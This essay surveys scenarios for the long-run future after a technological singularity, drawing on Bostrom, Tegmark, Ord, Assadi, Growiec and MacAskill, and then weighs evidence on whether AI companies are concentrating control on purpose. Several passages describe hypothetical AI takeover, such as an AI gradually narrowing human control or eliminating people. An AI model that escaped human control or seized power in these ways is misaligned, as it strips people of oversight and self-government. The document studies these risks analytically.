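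Vinge returned to futures without a singularity in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He contrasted a scenario in which nuclear powers return to planning for mutual destruction with an optimistic one in which people with hope, information and the means to communicate soon behave more wisely than their elites. The optimistic future is close to Brin's diamond and requires no superhuman minds.

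### One agency or several

Another way to sort end states is by the number of independent powers in them. A singleton has only one. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that a singleton's highest decision-making agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency must also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

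The definition doesn't specify what kind of agency this is. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an AI too powerful for anyone to challenge, or even a moral code that everyone shares, provided it includes effective means of enforcement. According to the EA Forum entry on the term, humanity only has to behave roughly like one coherent agent.

The moral code is the hardest of these to picture. Suppose every country accepted a rule against building a certain weapon, and all immediately stopped trading with any country that broke it. If they handled every other major global problem the same way, they would act as though a world government were making the decisions.

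A multipolar outcome is an end state in which several independent powers persist, as they do today. It differs from a singleton in the number of powers at the top, which doesn't determine how much say people have. A multipolar world could consist of three democracies or three dictatorships, and a voter in a democratic singleton would have more influence than a subject of any of those dictatorships.

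Even a democratic singleton might be impossible to leave. A singleton can by definition prevent internal threats to its supremacy, and a region that wanted independence would be such a threat. Voters could therefore replace the singleton's leaders at elections, but they could not change the arrangement itself unless its rules allowed them to.

Knowing who governs also isn't enough to predict what they will do. In the 1998 exchange, Bostrom suggested that the world would probably settle into whatever state best served the values of the people with the most influence when the first superintelligence appeared. If he was right, two dictators with equal power but different values would produce very different worlds.

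### When AI makes the decisions

The longest list is in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve scenarios. AI has the final say in six of them.

In the benevolent dictator scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society, and most people think this is good. The AI divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life, such as one for learning and one for religion, and people can move between them. It also enforces some rules everywhere, including a ban on building a rival superintelligence. In the protector god scenario, the AI intervenes only in ways that let people still feel in control of their lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

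The gatekeeper's only task is to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence, and it otherwise interferes as little as it can. The zookeeper keeps some humans alive, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the last two scenarios, no humans remain. The conquerors get rid of people because they see them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. The descendants replace people gently, so that the last humans are proud of them, like parents whose children have surpassed them.

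People's lives differ greatly across these scenarios, but people cannot remove the AI in any of them. The gatekeeper scenario comes closest to human self-government. A parliament could still decide on taxes, schools and even wars, but a law allowing research on superintelligence would have no effect. In the protector god scenario, people would sincerely believe they governed themselves, so a survey of how free they felt would not show who had the final say.

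In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2026) considers how people could come to live under such an AI, through either a sudden loss of control or one so gradual that they hardly notice it at first. The AI might initially let people decide matters that were less important to it, then narrow the range of those matters. People might also hand over some control voluntarily, only for the change to become permanent and coercive.

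This suggests that some of Tegmark's scenarios could be stages of one process. An AI that let people decide almost everything would resemble the gatekeeper at first and could resemble the zookeeper many years later. An end state has to last, so an observer who saw only the early years might easily misclassify the outcome.

Growiec leaves open the possibility of a good result, and asks what goals a superintelligence would need to guarantee humanity a good future and what would give people reason to believe that it would act for them. He and fellow economist Klaus Prettner had already put the best and worst cases into a model of economic growth in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In the best case, which they call "cornucopia", an AI perfectly aligned with human flourishing runs a fully automated economy to maximise people's long-run well-being, and the economy grows in proportion to the growth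 of computing power and robots. In the bad cases, a misaligned AI takes over and people die out, either immediately or later.

They then ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how much good the extra wealth does. For example, if extinction is worth 0, a future without the AI is worth 1 and cornucopia is worth 2, a planner who maximises expected value would accept any risk of extinction below 50 percent. If people who already have plenty gain little from more, so that cornucopia is worth only 1.1, the limit falls to about 9 percent.

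The planner is a hypothetical figure used to work out what would be best for everyone. In practice, companies and governments would decide how much risk to take, and they might gain more from success than most of the people they put at risk. The model also leaves out politics after the takeover. A cornucopia that people could end by switching off the AI would be politically very different from one they could not end, even if both economies grew at the same rate.

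### When people make the decisions

In Tegmark's enslaved god scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth. Whether the results are good or bad depends on who controls it, which could be a dictator, a company's board or an elected assembly. Tegmark seems to have had a small group in mind, since his book opens with a story in which a secret team at a technology company uses its AI to take over the world. Under a group like that, everyone else could change the arrangement only if the controllers still needed them for something.

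Tegmark named another scenario "1984", after George Orwell's novel. In it, a human-led surveillance state permanently bans research that could lead to superintelligence. The scenario matters to the political version of the singularity because it shows that a few people might gain permanent power without the most advanced AI. They would only need enough technology to watch everyone and stop anyone from building something better.

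Ordinary people are most clearly in charge in the egalitarian utopia. They have abolished private property, machines produce everything, and everyone has a guaranteed income. This society is stable only while nobody builds a superintelligence, so Tegmark suggests that a gatekeeper could protect it. People would then permanently give up the choice to build a superintelligence of their own in order to keep making their other decisions.

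His reversion scenario, in which humanity returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, also leaves humans in charge, but it could have many kinds of ruler. Villages might govern themselves, or a priesthood might decide which tools were sinful. Someone would also have to stop people from reinventing the technology they had given up, and Brin's argument about pyramids suggests that enforcement would be harsh.

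In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential, Toby Ord describes three kinds of dystopia from which civilisation could not recover, sorted by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small number of people want the existing order and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people mistakenly want it. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants it, but people cannot coordinate well enough to escape.

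Ord's examples of a desired dystopia include worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, give up technological progress forever, or replace people with machines that cannot feel anything. Brin's retreat could therefore be either an enforced or a desired dystopia, depending on whether the public agreed to it. Desired dystopias also show why rule by the many is not a sufficient safeguard. Suppose a large majority votes for a constitution that nobody can amend, and builds machines to enforce it. The voters govern themselves, but a century later their great-grandchildren live under rules they did not choose and cannot change.

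### When nobody decides

Tegmark's two remaining scenarios have no ruler. In self-destruction, people die out before they create a superintelligence, perhaps in a nuclear or biological war. In the libertarian utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences coexist peacefully because they respect one another's property. But the superintelligences would be far stronger than everyone else, so humans could hardly enforce property rights if the superintelligences stopped respecting them.

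Competition could also leave nobody in control. Ord's possible causes of an undesired dystopia include a race to the bottom in markets, population growth that drives down living standards, and evolution that favours spreading genes over anything people value. Guive Assadi, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, develops the idea in more detail in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defining an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main difference from Ord's undesired dystopia is that such a future could still be good.

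The rise of farming is the historical model. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land and so supported more people. When the two fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody was in a position to choose.

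Competition could shape the distant future in two ways. It could produce an equilibrium that lasts indefinitely, especially if technology stops changing and the most competitive practices have time to spread everywhere. It could also change what the competitors want. For example, digital minds that copied themselves would evolve quickly, and those most committed to their work might displace the rest. In an extreme case that Bostrom imagined, the minds stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. If their descendants later gained the power to stop competing and choose a future, competition would already have shaped their preferences.

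Settlers spreading through space might face the same pressure. Suppose one group uses everything it has to expand and doubles in size every century, while another spends some of its resources on art and grows 10 percent more slowly. If they start at the same size and growth stays exponential, the slower group is outnumbered about a thousand to one after ten thousand years, even if nobody attacks it.

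Many practices survive today even though they seem to be a competitive disadvantage. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People now have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient institutions, but neither condition has to last. The reply is reasonable for the very long run but gives little reason to expect an evolutionary future within the next few decades.

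Three conditions could allow people to choose instead. One is a world government, which could ban practices that pay off in competition but have bad results in the long run. It would have to last, though, because even a million years is only a tiny part of the time that the Earth can still support life.

Another condition is strong coordination among independent powers. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing without help from the state. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved each boat along one spot every day, and monitored one another. Countries achieved comparable coordination when they cut their use of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

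Coordination is harder when an agreement makes one side stronger. Two countries might agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and consider giving it 60 percent of the disputed territory. But the weaker country would have no assurance that its rival, now stronger, wouldn't come back for the rest. They could both place money in escrow, or jointly build robots to enforce the treaty, but each would have to trust the other not to have tampered with the robots. A 2015 programming contest tested this problem with software for verifying nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless, but it could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

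The remaining condition is a strong advantage of defence over attack, which would let a community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had something like this advantage until farmers had ships that could reach them. Something similar may happen on a much larger scale in tens of billions of years, once the expansion of the universe has cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

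Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Call a world government W, strong coordination C and a strong defensive advantage D. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no W) × P(no C, given no W) × P(no D, given no W and no C)

If each condition has a 40 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. This figure applies only if humanity does not die out and uncontrolled AI does not take over first. A 20 percent chance that one of those events happens lowers it to about 17 percent.

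Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility. Slightly less confidence is enough, since being 80 percent sure of each of the three conditions brings the bound below 1 percent. But the last belief would be hard to justify, because it means being 80 percent sure that defence would be dominant in a world where people had already failed both to form a government and to coordinate.

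For Assadi, humanity has chosen its future if the dominant actors could have picked it, or would have accepted it as a compromise. By this definition, humanity would have chosen its future even if only a tiny group had once decided what goals to give the AI systems that made and enforced all the important decisions. An end to uncontrolled competition is therefore compatible with a dictatorship.

### How good the future is

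In *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025), who helped distinguish the three intelligence explosions, separates Surviving from Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

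He illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of survival and a future only 10 percent as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percent of 80 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10 to just 12.5 percent would add as much as guaranteeing survival.

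The ratio depends heavily on the figure for quality. If surviving futures were already 80 percent as good as they could be, the two kinds of improvement would be worth the same. MacAskill's low figure is partly an ethical judgement. He thinks a society like ours without its worst flaws, and with plenty of everything people want, might still fall far short of the best futures. People who would be satisfied with such a society will find his figure much too low. He also concedes that improving the quality of the future may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, and doesn't claim it should come first.

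MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse define three degrees of success. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia has at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 percent. These definitions don't specify who governs, so in principle a society run by AI systems could reach eutopia if the systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

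His idea of viatopia is more political. Viatopia is a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, even though nobody yet knows what those are. It would plausibly have very little existential risk, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many futures still open and careful decision-making. A world ruled by a dictator whom nobody could correct would not qualify, even if everyone was rich and content, because other possible futures would be closed.

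### The lists side by side

In the table, a dash means the writer has no named end state in that row. "Nobody" means no one has the final say over the whole world, so Bostrom's multipolar outcome is listed there.

| Who has the final say | Brin | Bostrom | Tegmark | Ord | Assadi | Growiec |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Self-destruction | Multipolar outcome | Libertarian utopia; self-destruction | Undesired dystopia | Evolutionary future | — |
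| One person | — | Dictatorship as singleton | — | Enforced dystopia | World government | — |
| A few | Retreat | — | Enslaved god; 1984 | Enforced dystopia | World government; strong coordination | — |
| Many | Positive singularity | Democracy or shared moral code as singleton | Egalitarian utopia | Desired dystopia | World government; strong coordination | — |
| AI | Negative singularity | AI as singleton | Benevolent dictator; protector god; gatekeeper; zookeeper; conquerors; descendants | — | Digital minds shaped by competition | Cornucopia; takeover and extinction |

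The table omits Tegmark's reversion because it could belong in any of the human rows. It also omits Assadi's strong defensive advantage because each community would decide for itself and could have any kind of government. MacAskill has no column because each of his end states could fit in more than one row.

The row for one person has few entries. Brin's pyramids have kings at the top, and Tegmark's surveillance state could have a dictator, but only Bostrom treats a world dictatorship as a separate possibility. The number of rulers matters to everyone else because a junta can split, and each faction may then look for allies among the public. A lone dictator with obedient machines has no co-rulers who could break away and seek that support.

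Brin's four outcomes have no separate category for the high-technology oligarchy he feared. Bostrom's definition of a singleton would allow one run by a committee, although that isn't one of his standard examples. His scheme is weakest on multipolar worlds, where he counts the powers but doesn't distinguish how they treat their own people.

Tegmark's list has a different gap. Half of his scenarios are forms of AI rule, but none has several countries, some democratic and some not, that each use powerful AI and keep competing, which is the scenario closest to today's world. Ord set out to classify disasters, so he includes no good outcomes, and he covers AI takeover elsewhere in his book. Assadi leaves out AI takeover to concentrate on competition. Growiec considers what people should want from a superintelligence, but not what would happen if it obeyed only some people.

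The future that Brin himself now recommends does not fit well into any of the lists. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) wants AI systems to compete and hold one another accountable, as rival lawyers, businesses and scientists do. If this worked, no AI would have the final say, and people would benefit from the balance between them. But competition between lawyers is useful because courts enforce rules the lawyers did not write. In Assadi's terms, somebody has set up that competition for a purpose. If nobody could enforce rules on the AI systems, they might balance one another at first and then drift into an evolutionary future.

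### What each version of the singularity allows

A technological singularity is compatible with every row. If a superintelligence reliably obeys, the outcome depends on whom it obeys. That could be one person, a few people or an elected government. If it does not obey, it may rule by itself. If many superintelligences compete and nobody can restrain them, nobody has the final say.

The human version also allows all five, but for different reasons. Enhancement for everyone would fit rule by the many if no supplier controlled the equipment. Enhancement for one ruler or a small elite would fit the rows above it in the table. Rival groups that kept upgrading themselves for fear of falling behind could end up in an evolutionary future. Kurzweil's merger could lead to rule by AI if the machine part of each merged mind set the goals.

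A power-concentration singularity by definition fits only two rows, rule by one person and rule by a few. It can move to a third row if the rulers lose control of their machines, as Wood fears.

It is less clear whether the concentration has to cover the whole world. Suppose ten competing countries each have a dictator whom the population can't remove. The outcome is multipolar, because each dictator has the final say at home but none has it over the world. Any of them might still fall to a foreign rival, so on a strict reading none has permanent control. They would have it if defence became much stronger than attack. That advantage could let a peaceful community live as it pleased, but it would also stop outsiders from freeing people ruled by a tyrant.

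## Evidence that control is being concentrated on purpose

Rule by one person or a few is the end state that people are most often accused of planning. The accusation usually combines three claims: that control over advanced AI is already concentrated, that particular people are working to concentrate it, and that they want to keep it permanently. Each claim needs its own evidence. Control can become concentrated without anyone intending it. For example, two companies make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, mainly because designing one costs so much. A company may also try hard to beat its rivals without wanting permanent power over everyone else.

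### What would count as evidence

We can show that control is concentrated without knowing anyone's motives, but we need to know who owns the things AI depends on, such as chips and money, and how quickly others could replace them.

The best evidence that someone is concentrating control deliberately is a document in which they say so. Without one, we can look for acts that make little business sense except as a way to weaken others. Competition lawyers sometimes use a similar test. It helps rule out ordinary motives, which in this industry are mostly profit, security and the greater efficiency of one large project over several small ones.

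An intent to gain lasting domination is harder to show, because nearly every chief executive wants to stay ahead and ambition alone is weak evidence. An attempt to become impossible to remove would be much better evidence, for example if someone trained military AI to obey a single official, or blocked the board, court or election that could take away their power.

Most evidence that a company's leaders want lasting domination should change our minds only a little. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that they want it, and we then learn a fact that is twice as likely if they do as if they don't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so the probability becomes 2/11, or about 18 percent. Two more facts of the same strength would raise it to about 47 percent, but only if the facts were independent, which they rarely are. Any company that wants a larger market share will buy chips, lobby politicians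 and guard its models, so after the first of these acts the others add little.

Theories of a secret plan that nobody has documented deserve no weight, because they usually predict the same public events as ordinary competition does. A fact that is equally likely under both explanations doesn't favor either one, however often people repeat it.

### Computing power, money and votes

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These shares are approximate because the data don't cover every owner and Epoch AI converts different chips to a single unit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter.

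AI computing power is also split very unevenly between countries. Epoch AI found that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, citing national security. An Oxford University study described in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* found that American companies ran 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6.

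No country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Google's share of AI computing power, about a quarter, is therefore about as large as any country's share of the world economy. The comparison is a little unfair because single industries are nearly always more concentrated than the whole economy. Google's share would matter much more if AI became a large part of the economy. If AI produced a tenth of world output and Google's share of that matched its share of computing power, Google would account for 2.5 percent of world output, about four times Walmart's current share.

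The companies that own chips are also not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

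| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most computing power. Squaring each developer's share of the five developers' total, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the result gives about 4.5, so computing power was spread about as widely as if four or five companies had shared it equally. The five together probably used less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for advertising and social media, and other kinds of AI.

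The largest developers' share of the world's computing power could grow quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two start with 20 percent and quadruple their supply every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth at that rate would soon require spending that only a transformed economy could support.

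The companies that own most of the chips are also committing money to build more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to Bloomberg's count, cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That figure includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable with a single year of world output. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1 percent of world output. Very few organisations can spend this much, which keeps most potential competitors out whether or not anyone wants to exclude them.

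Economies of scale explain much of this concentration. In a 2017 email that OpenAI later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained why large clusters of chips had become important. A big cluster had previously let researchers run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. Once engineers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to be competitive. Sutskever thought that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he estimated that hardware costing less than $10 billion would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. OpenAI alone expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

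Voting rights concentrate control further. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the shareholder votes at Meta, according to its 2025 proxy statement, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to its annual report for 2024. These three men can outvote all the other shareholders of two companies that own about a third of the world's AI computing power. But Google's founders adopted their voting structure before the company went public in 2004, and Facebook's dates from 2009. Neither structure can have been designed to control today's AI, although both would be useful to someone who planned to do so now.

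### What OpenAI's founders wrote

The best documents about intentions also come from OpenAI's early years. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, put $38 million into it over its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By the summer of 2017, the founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power and began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company. Emails from these talks came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported, and OpenAI (2024) published a long selection. OpenAI was the defendant and chose which emails to include, so the selection probably makes Musk look worse than the full record would.

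Musk wanted between 50 and 60 percent of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. In an email that September, he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and three more seats would go to Sutskever, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman. Musk expected the board to grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". He would then have a quarter of the influence, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board opposed them, "we should probably lose".

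The proposed rules would have made Musk's loss of control less certain than he suggested. A new director would have needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked an appointment. Musk's four appointees could have voted together to keep the board at seven members and preserve his majority indefinitely. The other directors would have had the same veto, so Musk may only have wanted a board whose members trusted one another, but he would still have lost control only if his own appointees allowed it.

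Brockman and Sutskever had similar worries, and wrote to Musk on September 20, 2017 that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiation showed otherwise. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep his control as the company approached AGI, even if he didn't intend to at the time.

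Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

These emails are strong evidence that Musk sought control of the company, since he said so himself, but much weaker evidence that he wanted lasting domination. People who provide most of the money for a risky start-up often ask for a majority of the shares, and Musk wrote that he expected to give up control. However, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* reports that he said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it before, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. If he said this, it would be important, because inheritance would extend his control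 beyond his lifetime. But this is his opponent's recollection of a conversation, and OpenAI also recalls a different motive, that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to have an advantage. In July 2017 he listed what it needed to do, including "Lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a hardware start-up, would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors if the designs were real, and that with enough funding the founders would have "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This is a plan to exclude others from important technology, although Sutskever warned Musk against dictatorship two months later. He seems to have thought OpenAI would use such a lead well, and he and Brockman offered to make themselves easy to fire.

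Fear of someone else's dictatorship appears throughout the correspondence. In a 2016 email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk attributed a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" to Google's DeepMind. Brockman and Sutskever shared his fear of DeepMind, but they also feared what Musk might do and asked Altman how AGI connected to his political goals. This fits quite well with David Wood's argument that oligarchs seek power partly because they fear one another. Security is a real explanation for such behaviour, but not an entirely reassuring one, because someone who takes control to stop a dictator may be as hard to remove as the dictator would have been.

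Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, predicting that the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The ability to leave still mattered a great deal, and the formal right to fire the chief executive mattered less than people had assumed. The employees' threat worked because OpenAI needed them, so a similar threat will be less effective as its agents take over more of the research.

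### How the court case ended

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

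Because the claims were late, the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, warns against reading the result as approval of OpenAI's business structure. The verdict also does not address Musk's own intentions in 2017. Musk asked the court for an early final judgment so he could appeal, but by the time of the commentary, in late summer or autumn, the court had not granted it and he had not appealed.

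The remaining claims are more directly about exclusion. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding rivals and by making exclusive agreements about technology and computing power. In June the judge doubted that these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. She appointed a mediator on July 1 (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) noted that Musk seemed to be the only private litigant to have attacked the alliances among big technology companies so broadly. Musk competes with OpenAI and would benefit from winning.

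ChatGPT users brought a related case against Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by forcing the company to use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. So no court has yet found that the partnership illegally shut out competitors.

### Acts that keep others out

In August 2026 OpenAI ended its relationship with Cursor, a coding company, after Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Firms Drop Apple Antitrust Suit but Continue Case Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI gave up revenue from a large customer, so the decision does look like an attempt to weaken a rival. But a supplier in court with its customer's owner might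 well do the same for ordinary reasons. Cursor could also turn to other suppliers, so the decision gave OpenAI little lasting power.

A bigger concern is companies keeping their strongest models to themselves. METR's study of Anthropic, for instance, included models that the public could not use. A company that withholds a model loses sales, but it may do so to gain a head start in research or a private advantage over everyone else. It may also do so for security. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help for about $1,000 each. It studied published security fixes and attacked copies that had not yet received them. A company that thinks a stronger model could do more harm has good reason to delay its release.

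Altman planned for such delays before OpenAI had built anything. In November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. A rule like that can serve safety or concentrate power, so better evidence would be who inside the company may use an unreleased model, what they use it for, and whether anyone outside can check.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a cheap way to catch up. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters'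 *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from November, reports that one American official considered distillation the main reason the Chinese companies had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those companies called it one of several factors.

Copying was one of the main forces that could keep a follower close to a leader in the two-actor calculation, so a leading state that prevented all copying would find it easier to stay ahead. Profit is enough to explain the companies' position, because few businesses would spend billions on a product and then let rivals copy it for a small fee. The government's motive is more openly about relative power, though American officials would call it security. Neither motive shows that an individual or a company wants permanent control.

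China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

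These exemptions suit companies that want foreign customers, and a government that wanted to keep AI entirely to itself would be unlikely to have written them. But the draft would still let officials monitor exports and tighten the rules later. Exporters of the listed technologies must already register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The draft is reasonable evidence that the state wants more control over its AI industry. It is little evidence of a plan for world domination, since countries that fear being dominated adopt export controls too.

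### Political spending

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence regulation. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a network of political action committees called Leading the Future was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, by then OpenAI's president. The network favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Such a framework would leave fewer governments able to restrain the industry. Spending on direct lobbying is much lower. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $24 million.

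This spending is deliberate, but profit explains most of it. Lighter rules would benefit every American developer, including the donors' competitors, so they are a poor way for one company to gain control over the others. The industry is also divided. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards on AI. Critics could reply that safety rules protect established companies from newcomers who can't afford to comply. Both lighter and stricter rules can therefore look suspicious, so it is important to check what each proposal would do. Spending to weaken courts or elections would be much stronger evidence that donors want permanent power than spending to defeat a safety bill.

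### Evidence that power remains divided

The lead in AI still passes between companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI are too close for either to impose terms on the other. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a lead of about four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. OpenAI released an updated model later that month.

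Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You calculated that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, which roughly triples each year. Anthropic is therefore catching up, but the same growth could leave two companies with most of the world's computing power.

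Some of Anthropic's new computing capacity comes from Musk. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two big data centres in Memphis, and part of the other, for up to $15 billion a year. Someone who wanted to earn money from an expensive building would gladly rent a leading rival the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips, but someone determined to win a race for permanent control would be reluctant to. The deal is some of the better evidence against a plan for domination, because it shows what Musk did with a scarce resource rather than what he said.

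Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit the leaders. The best are Chinese and only a few months behind the leading models. A company can't withdraw or raise the price of a model that people have already copied. The GLM 5.3 experiment gives companies a reason to withhold models, but it also shows that serious abilities have already spread far beyond the leading laboratories. Running a strong model for millions of users still takes many chips, though, and a gap of a few months could matter a lot if progress became much faster.

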